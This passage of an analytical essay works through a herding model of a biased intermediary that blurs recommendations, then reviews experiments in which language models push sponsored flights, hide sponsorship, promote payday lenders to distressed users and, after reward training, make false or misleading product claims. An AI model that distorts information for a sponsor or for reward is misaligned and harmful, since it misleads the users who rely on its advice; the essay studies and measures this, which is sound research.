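| 0.3 to 0.5 | at least 1 − *b*, possibly below baseline | A vaguer signal is less likely to be bad. Below 1 − *b*, diners would ignore it and stay at home. |
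| 0.5 to *t*₂ | at least *b* | The signal will probably be good, and making diners ignore it would cost too much. |
| *t*₂ to 0.7 | just below *b* | Diners ignore the signal and go, so a bad signal cannot stop them. |
| Above 0.7 | baseline | Diners already go regardless, at no cost to the intermediary. |

Between *t*₁ and 0.3, the biased intermediary improves the information that diners get. At a belief of 0.25, a diner would ignore a baseline signal and stay at home. Raising precision to 0.75 costs the intermediary 0.025 and gives a 37.5% chance of a good signal, which she would follow. The expected gain from her alone is 0.375, 15 times the cost. As the belief falls, the precision needed rises and a good signal becomes less likely. Below a belief of about 0.06, the expected gain from one diner is less than the cost, though the chance of persuading later diners can justify the attempt at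 slightly lower beliefs.

For beliefs between 0.3 and 0.5, the theorem sets only a minimum precision, because lowering precision has mixed effects. At a belief of 0.4, cutting precision from 0.7 to 0.6 raises the chance of a good signal from 46% to 48%. A bad signal then lowers the belief to 0.31 instead of 0.22, but a good one raises it only to 0.5 instead of 0.61. The cut carries a penalty of 0.05 and gains 0.02 on this diner, so it makes sense only if its effect on later diners is worth the remaining 0.03. Arghal and colleagues give the example of a political campaign among voters who want to back the winner. If the candidate is probably losing, the campaign may do better with a confusing ad than a clear one.

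When the belief is above 0.5, the intermediary could keep diners coming by making their signals too weak to follow, but it would bear the cost of doing so with every diner. Suppose precision costs 5 per unit to change and the belief is 0.55. Lowering precision from the baseline of 0.7 to 0.55 would cost 0.75 per diner, or 7.5 in total. At the baseline, there is a 48% chance that the next diner stays at home. Even if everyone after her then did the same, the expected loss would be only 4.8, so the intermediary leaves precision at the baseline. When changing precision costs little, the intermediary lowers it instead.

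In that range, the intermediary has no single best precision. At exactly *b*, a diner with a bad signal is indifferent between going and staying at home, and the model assumes that she follows the signal and stays at home. At any lower precision she goes, but the intermediary could always do slightly better by moving closer to *b*, so it stays as close below *b* as it can.

### A cut of 0.05

Suppose the public belief is 0.65. At the baseline precision of 0.7, the next diner follows her signal. The signal is bad with probability *b* + *q* − 2*bq* = 0.65 + 0.7 − 0.91 = 0.44, and the biased intermediary then loses her. A good signal would raise the belief to about 0.81 and start a herd, in which every later diner comes regardless of her own signal. A bad one would lower the belief to 0.44. If the intermediary never changed the precision, its expected total loss would be about 3.

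Instead, the intermediary can lower precision to just under 0.65. This costs 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025, and the diner goes regardless of her signal. Her choice therefore reveals nothing about that signal, so the belief stays at 0.65 and the intermediary makes the same cut for every later diner. The total cost is 0.025/(1 − 0.9) = 0.25.

The intermediary can't do better by choosing a precision at which the next diner would follow her signal. The restaurant is bad with probability 0.35, so even a perfect signal would turn her away 35% of the time. A less precise signal that she still followed would turn her away more often, because the restaurant is probably good and the signal would more often be wrong about it. The intermediary would therefore expect to lose at least 0.35 on this diner alone, before counting later diners or the loss from any change in precision, compared with 0.25 for keeping everyone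 coming.

An intermediary needs little foresight to distort information here. Even one that cared only about the current diner would make the same cut, since it would accept a loss of 0.025 to avoid an expected loss of 0.44.

An altruistic intermediary with the same belief about the restaurant, facing the same diners and prices, would buy the perfect signal. It would pay 0.15 once, less than the other intermediary spends, and no diner would make a mistake from then on.

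Unlike Banerjee's herd, which continues on its own once started, the herd in this example lasts only while the intermediary keeps paying to reduce precision, because the belief of 0.65 is below the baseline precision of 0.7. If precision returned to the baseline for a single diner, she would follow her signal and the others would learn from her. The diners in this model see that the intermediary has cut the precision, but no individual diner can do anything about it, because her best response to such a weak signal is to ignore it.

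### Two ways to measure the harm

The cut looks minor if the measure is the next diner's average chance of error, which rises only from 0.30 to 0.35.

Later diners lose more, because at the baseline they would have learned from the people before them. A herd would still have formed, but on better evidence. If the restaurant is bad, the next diner gets a misleading good signal with probability 0.3, and she and everyone after her go. If she and the diner after her both get bad signals, everyone from then on stays home. If she gets a bad signal and the diner after her gets a good one, the belief returns to 0.65 and the process starts again. The herd is therefore wrong with probability 0.3/(1 − 0.7 × 0.3), or about 0.38. If the restaurant is good, the herd is wrong with probability 0.3²/(1 − 0.3 × 0.7), or about 0.11.

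| Probability of a wrong choice | Precision 0.7 for everyone | Precision just under 0.65 for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Next diner, average over both states | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Later diners in the long run, average over both states | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| Next diner, if the restaurant is bad | 0.30 | 1 |
| Later diners in the long run, if it is bad | 0.38 | 1 |
| Next diner, if it is good | 0.30 | 0 |
| Later diners in the long run, if it is good | 0.11 | 0 |

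The cut in precision raises the average error by 0.05 for the next diner and by about 0.14 for those far behind her. If the restaurant is bad, all of the next 1,000 diners go there. At the baseline, an average of about 380 would have gone, although usually either nearly all or almost none would. More diners would not correct the mistake, since no one's choice reveals a signal while the cut lasts.

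If the restaurant is good, the cut in precision prevents every error. But the intermediary does not know whether the restaurant is good, and its policy is the same either way. If it starts with a belief of 0.65 that the restaurant is good, there is a 35% chance that it sends every diner to a bad one.

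## Which assumptions does the herding result depend on?

In the example with a public belief of 0.65, a biased intermediary kept every diner coming for a total cost of 0.25. This result assumes that the intermediary knows no more than the public, that its signals err equally often in both directions, and that everyone can see how precise those signals are. It also assumes that changing precision is costly, that the intermediary cares about later diners, and that diners follow Bayes' rule. Arghal and colleagues acknowledge that the first three assumptions limit where their model applies.

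The tests below drop one assumption at a time. Unless noted, they use the earlier numbers: a baseline precision of 0.7, a loss of 1 for each wrong choice or missed sale, a cost of 0.5 per unit of precision changed, and a discount factor of 0.9. The worked figures are calculated from the model and do not appear in the paper.

### An intermediary that knows the truth

Suppose the intermediary knows whether the restaurant is good, and diners know that it knows. At a belief of 0.65, blurring everyone's signals costs 0.25, but an intermediary with a good restaurant can instead buy one perfect signal for 0.15. That signal will certainly be good, and everyone after the diner who receives it will copy her. An intermediary with a bad restaurant can't do this, because a perfect signal would reveal that the restaurant is bad. Diners who follow this reasoning take a blurred signal as proof of a bad restaurant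 and stay at home.

Diners can lose this protection at beliefs above 0.67, where blurring for everyone costs less than one perfect signal. An intermediary with a good restaurant may then blur too, so diners can no longer infer much from blurring. They also lose the protection if they don't realize that the intermediary knows the truth.

A better-informed intermediary can also start a herd by disclosing information. *Persuading Crowds* (Lorecchio, 2022) studies a principal who wants people to take a particular action and knows more than they do, though they also have private information. The principal can make one disclosure that starts a herd immediately, or let people learn from one another for a while. For a broad class of private signals, the principal benefits from letting people learn first only if information against its preferred action is rare enough, because few people would then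 break a favorable herd.

A single disclosure can achieve less when people have their own information. Kamenica and Gentzkow's seller, with 30% good products, could persuade a buyer 60% of the time. If buyers also had private signals that were right 70% of the time, the disclosure would have to raise their belief that the product is good to just above 70% for all of them to buy regardless of their own signals. It could do that at most 0.3/0.7, or about 43%, of the time.

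### Signals that err mostly one way

In *Herd Design*, Arieli, Gradwohl and Smorodinsky (2023) let a sender choose one signal design of any kind, including a slanted one. Each person then receives an independent signal from that design. They ask whether the sender can influence people as effectively when they watch one another as when they are isolated.

With only two actions, such as going or staying at home, the conditions always hold, so the sender can get as close as it likes to the result it would achieve with an isolated buyer. If the prior is again 0.3 and every diner has a symmetric signal of precision 0.7, the crowd ends up at the restaurant about 21% of the time. A sender free to design the signal can raise this to almost 60%, but half of those herds are at bad restaurants.

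The design that does this is very different from the seller's test. In one version, bad news is common but very weak, and good news is rarer the stronger it is. Early diners mostly stay at home, and each one who does lowers the belief slightly. A diner who goes has probably received news only just strong enough to persuade her, so her choice moves the belief to just above 0.5. Bad news is then too weak to change anyone's mind, and a herd begins.

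With three or more actions, the sender may do worse with a crowd. Suppose diners can skip the restaurant, have a drink or stay for dinner, and the sender wants the belief to settle at one of two intermediate points. The belief can reach the lower point only if some good signals are strong, because otherwise everyone would make the same choice before then and the belief would stop moving. But as the belief nears the upper point, a diner with one of those strong signals jumps to a more extreme action, which Arieli and colleagues call overshooting. Whether this hurts the sender depends on how wide a range of beliefs supports each action.

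### Precision that diners cannot see

Blurring worked at a belief of 0.65 because diners knew their signals were weak and ignored them. If diners instead wrongly assume that precision is always 0.7, they follow their signals whenever the public belief is between 0.3 and 0.7. An intermediary that cares only about the current diner can then influence her only by changing how likely a good signal is.

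With a prior of 0.65, the probability of a good signal is 56% at the baseline and 50% if the message is pure noise. The intermediary would therefore lose customers by lowering precision, and it stops doing this. It would even pay for a perfect signal if precision cost less than 0.3 per unit.

At a belief of 0.4, the intermediary gains from blurring the signal, because cutting precision to 0.5 raises the chance of a good signal from 46% to 50%. If the diner could see the cut, the intermediary would have to stop at 0.6, because she would ignore a weaker signal and stay at home. But the cut of 0.2 gains only 0.04, so it is worthwhile only if changing precision costs less than 0.2 per unit. At the usual cost of 0.5 per unit, the cut would cost 0.1. A short-sighted intermediary would therefore leave precision alone at every belief, so hiding the changes removes the distortion at this cost.

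The cut does a lot of damage, though, when the intermediary finds it worth making. The diner follows a recommendation that is no more informative than a coin toss and is wrong half the time, whereas she would be wrong 40% of the time if she had no recommendation and stayed at home. Later diners also treat her choice as evidence, although it contains none. The table shows where the crowd ends up if the belief starts at 0.4 and the intermediary sends noise to every diner who would act on it.

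| Long-run outcome | Precision really is 0.7 | Precision is secretly 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone goes, if the restaurant is good | 62% | 33% |
| Everyone goes, if it is bad | 11% | 33% |
| Everyone goes, average over both | 32% | 33% |
| The herd is wrong | 22% | 47% |

The intermediary's long-run gain is tiny, and the crowd's error rate more than doubles.

Wary diners avoid the false herd but still lose the benefit of the information. If they expected a precision of 0.7, the short-sighted intermediary would cut it. If they expected noise, they would ignore the message, and the intermediary would leave precision at 0.7 to save money. The only stable outcome is an average precision of 0.6. At that level, a good signal leaves a diner indifferent between going and staying at home, so the recommendation is worth nothing to her.

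### Free changes in precision

When changes cost 0.5 per unit, the biased intermediary already visibly blurs information at every belief from just above 0.5 to 0.7. Making changes free therefore matters more at lower beliefs, where the cost limits how long the intermediary keeps trying to persuade people.

Suppose the belief is 0.3 and changing the signal's precision costs nothing. The intermediary sends the first diner a signal of precision 0.7, which is good 42% of the time and raises the belief to 0.5. If the signal is bad, the belief falls to 0.16, and the next diner gets a signal of precision 0.84, just strong enough for her to follow. The belief has reached 0.5 in 57% of cases by the second diner and in nearly 60% by the third. A barely informative signal can then push the belief just above 0.5, sometimes after a few attempts, and the intermediary blurs from then on. It succeeds about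 as often as in *Herd Design*, using only symmetric signals. The ban on slanted signals therefore protects diners much less when the intermediary can reset precision for each of them at little cost.

If changing a signal's precision carried no penalty, an altruistic intermediary could also give the first diner a perfect signal, and nobody would then make a mistake. In practice, writing a vague message may take an AI system less work than researching a precise one. That would favor the biased intermediary, but the model applies the same penalty to lowering precision as to raising it.

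The shape of the cost also matters. Arghal and colleagues assume that each further improvement in precision costs no more than the one before, which is why the altruistic intermediary often jumps straight to a perfect signal. If raising precision to *q* instead costs 5(*q* − 0.7)², each further improvement costs more than the one before. At an even belief, an altruistic intermediary that considers only the current diner then stops at a precision of 0.8, where its combined cost and expected loss is 0.25, compared with 0.3 at the baseline and 0.45 with a perfect signal.

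### How far ahead the intermediary looks

Patience can make a biased intermediary distort less. Suppose changing precision costs 7 per unit and the belief is 0.65. An intermediary that cares only about the next diner pays 0.35 to blur her signal, because otherwise it has a 44% chance of losing her. One that also cares about later diners would have to pay 0.35 for each of them, which totals 3.5 after discounting. Its expected total loss from leaving precision at the baseline is only about 3, so the patient intermediary lets diners learn.

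At the original cost of 0.5, the intermediary would choose to blur however patient it was. To keep diners coming without paying, it would need to raise the belief from 0.65 to above 0.7. Bayes' rule allows this at most 0.65/0.7, or 93%, of the time. The remaining risk of losing every diner, at least 7%, is worse than paying 0.025 per diner.

Lorecchio finds a similar pattern with a better-informed principal. The more patient the principal is, the less it gains from letting people learn from one another. In the limit, it does no better than by disclosing information once at the start.

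### Diners who misjudge evidence

People who give their own signals too much weight are harder to herd. Suppose each diner treats her signal as if she had received it twice, while the public belief still follows Bayes' rule. At a belief of 0.65, the intermediary must then cut precision to about 0.58 to make her ignore a bad signal. This raises its cost per diner from 0.025 to about 0.06, still far less than the 0.44 it would expect to lose at the baseline.

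Diners who overweight their own signals also end up in better herds when there is no interference. When diners start with an even belief and each signal is right 70% of the time, the herd is right 84% of the time if they weigh their signals correctly. If they give their signals double weight, it takes more agreement to start a herd, and the herd is right 93% of the time. If they give their signals half weight, everyone copies the first diner, who is right 70% of the time.

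The direction of people's bias matters more than whether they are Bayesian. In simulations by Arghal and colleagues, the language models that played buyers overreacted to signals that contradicted their beliefs and needed a stronger public belief before they joined a herd. These errors make the intermediary's job harder, whereas trusting the crowd too much would make it easier.

### Does higher precision always raise welfare?

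Arghal and colleagues state in a lemma that if one rule for setting precision gives at least as much precision as another at every public belief, social welfare is at least as high under the first rule.

The earlier example of a slightly better-informed first diner, based on the 1992 paper by Bikhchandani and colleagues, contradicts the lemma. The model shows how large the loss is. From an even belief with a precision of 0.70 for everyone, a herd starts only when one choice is two ahead of the other. It is right with probability

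0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.49/0.58, or about 0.845.

If only the first diner's precision rises to 0.71, everyone copies her, and the herd is right with probability 0.71.

| Precision | Herd is right | Expected total loss, discounted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 for everyone | 0.845 | 1.97 |
| 0.71 for the first diner, 0.70 for the rest | 0.71 | 2.90 |
| 0.71 for everyone | 0.857 | 1.85 |

The first diner gains, but total losses rise by almost half. The reversal occurs at any discount factor above about 0.34. It doesn't depend on what indifferent diners do, because it also appears in the earlier comparison of 0.71 with 0.69, where nobody is indifferent.

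The lemma's proof wrongly assumes that, under every policy, welfare is convex in the public belief, meaning that spreading beliefs further apart never lowers welfare on average. Convexity holds under the best policy but not under a fixed precision of 0.70. With that precision, the expected total loss is 1.85 at a belief of 0.70, where the next diner still follows her signal, and jumps to 2.90 at 0.71, where she does not.

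Part of the claim still holds. A better signal never hurts the diner who receives it, and making it perfect never hurts anyone, because her choice then reveals the truth. An altruistic intermediary that follows its best policy also leaves diners no worse off than the baseline. It could always leave precision unchanged, so it spends money only if the welfare gain is at least as large.

But the lemma also means the model never lets an altruistic intermediary lower precision, even when the intermediary should. Suppose the belief is 0.52 and the intermediary lacks the resources to raise precision. At the baseline precision, one diner who goes is enough to start a herd, and the eventual herd is wrong about 24% of the time. Lowering only the first diner's precision to 0.68 keeps the next diner's choice informative and cuts that figure to about 20%. *The Positive Effect of Garbling on Social Learning*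 examines a regulator who can only garble people's private signals.

### The limits of good intentions

In the model of Arghal and colleagues, an altruistic intermediary can end all mistakes by buying one perfect signal. Many real intermediaries can't create information like this. A ratings site, for example, may control only how much each visitor sees of earlier visitors' choices.

Brandl, Huang and Jain (2026), in *On the Inefficiency of Social Learning*, study a benevolent planner in that position. The planner sees people's choices but not their private signals. It decides what to tell each person about earlier choices and can offer her a payment for taking a particular action. Unlike in the restaurant examples, private signals here are occasionally strong enough to overturn any herd, so a wrong herd always ends eventually. Brandl and colleagues call learning efficient if the expected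 number of wrong choices is finite.

Without a planner, whether learning is efficient depends on how rare very strong signals are. Suppose the chance that a signal alone would put someone's belief below *x* shrinks like *x*^α as *x* approaches zero. Learning is efficient if and only if α is less than 1. In the borderline case where α is 1 and all private beliefs are equally likely, one person in 100 gets a signal that alone would put her belief below 1%, but such signals are still too rare for learning to be efficient.

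When learning is inefficient without a planner, no way of disclosing earlier choices can make it efficient. The more the planner tells people about what others chose, the fewer mistakes they make, but the more they copy and the less their own choices reveal to the people after them. Limited disclosure can still help. In one example, nearly all signals are correct with probability 2/3, and a tiny share are always correct. Hiding the first person's choice from the second gives the third two independent choices to learn from, and the chance of a wrong herd falls from about 1/3 to about 7/27.

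Learning is inefficient because people choose what is best for themselves. A planner who could dictate how each person responds to their own signal could make it efficient. In *Informational Herding, Optimal Experimentation, and Contrarianism*, Smith, Sørensen and Tian (2021) show that, under a common condition on signals, this planner should make people lean against the action that currently looks best, and lean harder the better it looks. In *Optimal Design for Social Learning*, Che and Hörner similarly find that the best recommender system misleads some early users by over-recommending a new product, because their experience helps later users.

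Payments can replace the power to dictate choices, but only if the planner can keep offering them. Brandl and colleagues prove that efficient learning requires the planner to offer infinitely many people payments that come arbitrarily close to the full value of a right choice. The amount the planner actually pays can be arbitrarily small. It offers money only when the evidence overwhelmingly favors one action, and only for choosing the other, so hardly anyone collects. People who decline still reveal that their signals were not strong enough to make them accept.

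## Do language models distort information when they are given a reason to?

The herding model assumes an intermediary that can work out when to blur a signal and then does so. Experiments show that language models can distort information when their instructions give them a reason. Experiments on small models also support the claim that models learn to distort from training that rewards something else, such as sales or user approval. Researchers have barely tested whether the assistants people already use distort what they pass on.

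### The car-buying simulation

Arghal and colleagues tested their theory with EXAONE Deep 32B, a 2025 reasoning model from LG AI Research. The same model played the intermediary, the message writer and the buyers. The product was a new electric car that was either good for everyone or bad for everyone. The good car had a range of 290 miles, a five-star safety rating and a 92% share of owners who would buy it again, compared with 155 miles, three stars and 41% for the bad one.

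Buyers arrive one at a time, each with a profile listing their age, city, planned use for the car and worries about it. The intermediary sees the earlier buyers' decisions and chooses how precise the next message will be. The writer turns the car's fact sheet into a message of up to 100 words that fits the buyer's profile and the chosen precision. The buyer reads the message and the list of earlier decisions, reports a belief about the car, and decides whether to buy it.

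Arghal and colleagues used 100 combinations of five prices per unit of change in precision (0.1 to 0.9), four baselines (0.6 to 0.9) and five discount factors (0 to 1). They also solved the model numerically to find the best policy for comparison.

The language model's choices roughly followed the predicted pattern. With an altruistic objective, it paid for high precision while the public belief was uncertain and stopped once the belief was strong. With a biased objective, it spent heavily to shift an unfavorable belief, cut precision near an even belief, and left precision unchanged once buyers would buy anyway. At most public beliefs, its choice was within 10% of the best precision.

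Ten per cent is a loose standard here. In the restaurant example, cutting precision from 0.7 to just under 0.65 was enough to keep every diner coming, so an intermediary that never cut precision would be less than 8% away from that policy. The dip in precision near an even belief is therefore better evidence of strategy than the 10% figure.

### What the 40 to 50% figure measures

When the car was bad and the intermediary wanted people to buy it, social welfare was 40 to 50% lower than when all buyers received baseline messages. The simulation and the numerical solution with Bayesian buyers both showed this drop. Welfare in the model consists only of losses from wrong choices, so those losses grew by 40 to 50%. Ignoring discounting, if 300 of 1,000 buyers would have bought the bad car without intervention, 420 to 450 would buy it with it.

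All of these runs fix the car as bad, and the restaurant example shows how much that can matter. At a public belief of 0.65 and a discount factor of 0.9, blurring raises diners' total discounted loss from 3.8 to 10 (about 160%) if the restaurant is bad. The average loss over both states rises less, from 2.2 to 3.5 (58%), because blurring also prevents every mistake about a good restaurant. Like the 160% figure, the 40 to 50% figure covers only the harm from pushing a bad product.

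### What the prompts told the models

The intermediary's prompt states its objective, the penalty for changing precision and the formula for its payoff. The simulation therefore tests whether a model can pursue a biased objective, but cannot show whether it would adopt one without being told to.

The prompt also departs from the theory in how it describes precision. No message in the theory is worse than a coin toss, but in the prompt a low-precision message "will likely suggest NOT BUY" if the car is probably good. By the same logic, a low-precision message about a bad car favors buying it. An intermediary that wants sales and suspects the car is bad can therefore work out that it should ask for low precision without understanding herds.

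The message writer has access to the same description and to the car's actual quality, so it can meet a request for low precision by making a bad car sound good. Some of the fall in welfare may therefore come from misleading messages, which the formal model rules out, rather than from vague ones.

Arghal and colleagues checked the language model that wrote the messages by having another model estimate the precision of 6,000 messages. The estimates differed from the requested precision by only 0.025 on average. This shows that one model can estimate the precision requested of another, but measuring the actual precision would require counting how often readers ended up with the right belief.

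The simulation also departs from the theory in what buyers know. Blurring signals when the belief is favorable depends on buyers knowing that their signals are weak. Arghal and colleagues describe signal precision as known to buyers, but the buyers' prompt contains only the message and the earlier decisions. Buyers have to guess the precision from the wording, so the simulation is closer to the earlier case of hidden precision.

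The other mismatch is in how patience is modeled. The payoff formula in the prompt discounts the cost of changing precision but counts every buyer in full. At a discount factor of 0, the theory's intermediary cares only about the current buyer, but the formula still gives later buyers full weight and removes the cost of nearly all changes in precision. Arghal and colleagues report that intermediaries that ignore social learning get much lower payoffs. The numerical solution is better evidence for this than the runs with language models.

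### Buyers who do not follow Bayes' rule

The simulated buyers overreacted to signals that contradicted their beliefs, which made them harder to herd, and updated their beliefs too little when a signal agreed with them. These errors were in how they formed beliefs, because their decisions matched the beliefs they reported. They bought when they put the chance of a good car above 50%, and they would pay for a prize that depended on the car being good only if its price was below their stated probability.

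This matters because the theory's best policy relies on exact thresholds. If precision is only just below the public belief, a buyer who overreacts to a bad signal doesn't buy, and this breaks the herd. When Arghal and colleagues gave the simulated buyers the policy that is optimal for Bayesian buyers, it performed worse than the theory predicts. The language model's policy worked better on them. The model reduced its spending gradually, instead of stopping abruptly as the theory's policy does, and kept trying to persuade buyers at very low beliefs.

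Arghal and colleagues interpret these differences as the intermediary adapting to buyers who overreact. They also note that the model avoided precisions near 0.5 and 1. Other researchers have found a similar tendency to pick middling numbers in language models' survey answers, and a simpler explanation is that this tendency alone made the policy smoother. None of the paper's three pairings matches the language-model intermediary with Bayesian buyers. That pairing would help to decide between the two explanations, because an intermediary that was adapting to overreaction should move closer to the theory's thresholds when the buyers are Bayesian.

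Human subjects in other studies have made similar errors, which gives some reason to think the simulated buyers resemble people. But the simulation included no human participants, which Arghal and colleagues name as a limitation.

### Instructions to favor a sponsor

Experiments with sponsored products use a more realistic incentive than a formula in a prompt. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated an experiment by Wu and colleagues. Wu and colleagues had found that most of 23 models would recommend a sponsored flight at about twice the price of the alternative. Maier and colleagues ran 100 trials on each of ten open-weight models and two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The model's instructions described a travel site with sponsorship agreements. The user wanted to fly to Mumbai, and the model could offer a sponsored flight for $1,200 to $1,500 or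 another on a comparable schedule for $500 to $700.

The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time on average, with rates from 17% for Phi-4-mini to 81% for Qwen3.5-9B. The two OpenAI models averaged 53%. When the user asked for a neutral comparison table first, the rates fell to 1% for the open-weight models and 0% for the OpenAI models. The models could evidently compare the flights, so the original recommendations did not result from an inability to tell which was cheaper.

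In a second task, the user named the cheaper flight and asked to book it. The open-weight models still brought up the sponsored alternative in 42% of trials, and in 72% of those cases they did not make the sponsorship clear. In a third task, the models were instructed to promote payday lenders, and the user described being in financial distress. The open-weight models promoted the lenders in 96% of trials, and the OpenAI models did so in all 200. This result mostly measures obedience to a harmful instruction, because the models had little to work out for themselves.

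These rates depend on how researchers score the answers. An early version of the experiment put the rate for sponsored flights at only 4.7%, because the model that judged the answers used up its word allowance before giving a verdict. Another error made models appear to disclose the sponsorship almost always, because the judge read their private reasoning as well as their replies.

The car simulation and the flight experiment have no human audience, but *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments in which 2,012 people each chose an e-book to keep. The researchers randomly chose a fifth of the books to be sponsored. Some participants used a search page, and others talked to one of five models: GPT-5.2 (OpenAI), Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic), Gemini 3 Pro (Google), DeepSeek v3.2 (DeepSeek) or Qwen3 235b (Alibaba).

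| How the books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books ranked high | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, model told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat, model told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Detection accuracy is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero. The second and third rows give the most informative comparison because they share the same chat interface and order of books. Telling the model to persuade raised the share of participants choosing a sponsored book by 34 percentage points. Labels and a warning lowered that share by less than 6 points, which was not statistically significant. The five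 models did not differ significantly within any condition.

The experiment shows that models can redirect people's choices, but it does not show that they ended up worse off. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so they were no worse on average than the others. When Salvi and colleagues offered participants $1 in place of their book, between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between conditions. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, that share fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups the model had tried to persuade. An experiment with bad sponsored products would be a harder test and a better guide to social welfare. The participants also chose alone, so one person's choice could not mislead later participants.

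### Distortion learned from reward

Training, like instructions, can give a model an incentive to distort information, because distorted messages may earn more reward. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for congressional candidates, and social media posts about news stories. They instructed the models to stay truthful. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 people with different biographies, who compared two messages at a time.

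El and Zou first trained each model on the messages that the audience preferred. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. They then used GPT-4o to check 1,024 new messages per task against the original product description, biography or article. The table compares models trained by the second method with their untrained versions. The last column shows results for an audience defined by age, income and other demographic facts instead of biographies.

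| Task and distortion | Model | Win rate against untrained version | Share of messages, before and after | Relative change | Relative change, second audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, misrepresentation | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% | +40% | +6% |
| Sales, misrepresentation | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% | +14% | +47% |
| Elections, disinformation | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% | +27% | +8% |
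| Elections, disinformation | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% | +26% | +2% |
| Social media, disinformation | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% | +189% | +77% |
| Social media, disinformation | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% | −29% | −3% |

The clearest case is Qwen's social media posts, where the number with false information rose from about 17 to 49 out of 1,024. One post about a bombing gave the death toll as 80, when the article said at least 78. The 14% rise for Llama's sales pitches amounts to about three more misleading pitches in 1,024. El and Zou's abstract reports this rise alongside a 6.3% gain in sales, but that gain comes from a model trained by the simpler method, for which misrepresentation rose by only 5.7%. The gain also reflects a win rate of 56.3% in comparisons between two pitches, rather than actual sales. Human readers also preferred the trained Llama model's pitches, in 520 out of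 925 comparisons.

The audience saw only the messages, so an invented detail could win votes without any risk of losing them, whereas real customers can read reviews or return a product. The comparison with untrained models also does not show how much of the change comes from the reward rather than from further training of any kind. Training the same models for an audience that could check the facts would separate these two effects.

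Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, found a much larger effect. They tested versions of Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b trained for immediate user satisfaction with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. In each test, a shopper wants a product with a particular feature and can see only prices, while the assistant has data on three products. The researchers altered the data on the cheapest product so that the feature was present, absent or not mentioned, for a total of 3,600 scenarios.

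When the feature was absent, Llama-3-8b claimed it was present 11.8% of the time before RLHF and 67.9% afterwards. When the data did not mention the feature, the rate rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. When the feature was present, the rate rose from 87.5% to 97.8%.

Suppose a product is as likely to have a feature as to lack it. By Bayes' rule, the assistant's claim that the feature is present should make a shopper 88% sure of it before RLHF, but only 59% sure afterwards. After RLHF, the assistant says far less often that the feature is missing, though it is still right about 95% of the time when it does. The seller in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model produces the same pattern by failing only bad products and passing many other bad ones. However, that seller's buyers know the rule, while this shopper has no way of knowing how much less reliable RLHF has made the assistant's positive claims.

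To distinguish strategic distortion from ordinary error, where a model has the facts wrong, Liang and colleagues measured the model's belief about each feature by asking it a multiple-choice question and recording the probability of its answer. After RLHF, the model's claims followed these beliefs much less closely, but the beliefs had not become much less accurate. This fits strategic distortion, since the false claims served the reward and did not come from confusion.

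Liang and colleagues estimated how much each kind of misleading language reduced the value that people got from their purchases. True statements that create a false impression did the most harm, and the loss from them rose from 0.49 to 0.89 on the study's scale after RLHF. Vague qualifiers such as "may" and "some" reduced that value by 0.15 before RLHF and had no measurable effect after it. A theory in which the intermediary can only make its signals less precise therefore leaves out true but misleading statements.

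Liang and colleagues also gave larger models a conflict of interest through instructions alone, asking them to serve both the user and an institution with commercial goals. Unsupported claims increased by about 26% in GPT-4o-mini and 27% in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A language model did the labeling, and human raters agreed with one another only slightly more than expected by chance, so these figures are less reliable than the results for product features, where the researchers controlled the facts.

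The evidence that training with rewards leads models to distort information comes from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which the researchers trained for a single goal. Companies train commercial assistants for other goals too, including accuracy, and these experiments cannot show how much distortion would result from training for all of those goals together.

### Assistants that people already use

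Advertising has given the companies that run assistants a motive to distort information. According to Maier and colleagues, Google extended ads to its AI Overviews on desktop in May 2025, and OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in January 2026. This motive is not evidence of distortion, and the companies describe arrangements that would keep ads separate from advice. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) collects their public documentation, in which Microsoft describes the paid ads in Copilot as separate from the assistant's own response, and Google says that ads can appear above, below and, in some markets, within AI Overviews.

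Google also reports using the text of the generated answer to choose which ads to show, according to *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026). Strategic distortion would instead require the ad, or the prospect of selling one, to influence the answer. The experiments with flights and books created that influence by writing it into the model's instructions, and the companies do not report doing the same in their documentation.

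Finding out whether consumer AI products distort information for commercial reasons would mean testing the products themselves. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of product recommendations from major AI providers, notes that most earlier researchers sent their own questions to models through developer interfaces instead of using the consumer versions. Even when an audit of a consumer product finds biased recommendations, the bias might come from training data or ordinary error. Researchers would have to compare the same assistant's answers with and without a sponsor to trace the bias to a commercial motive.

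A sponsor's influence may also enter before the assistant recommends anything. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) uses a synthetic shopping agent to study a platform that chooses which questions to ask. The platform might ask a buyer how much she cares about battery life, because the sponsored phone has the best battery, but not about the camera, which matters more to her. Even if she answers truthfully, the program that makes the recommendation can pick the wrong phone by following her answers, without having any information about the sponsor. An auditor who checked only whether the recommendation matched her answers would find nothing wrong.

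## Does the need to keep users' trust keep an AI's reports accurate?

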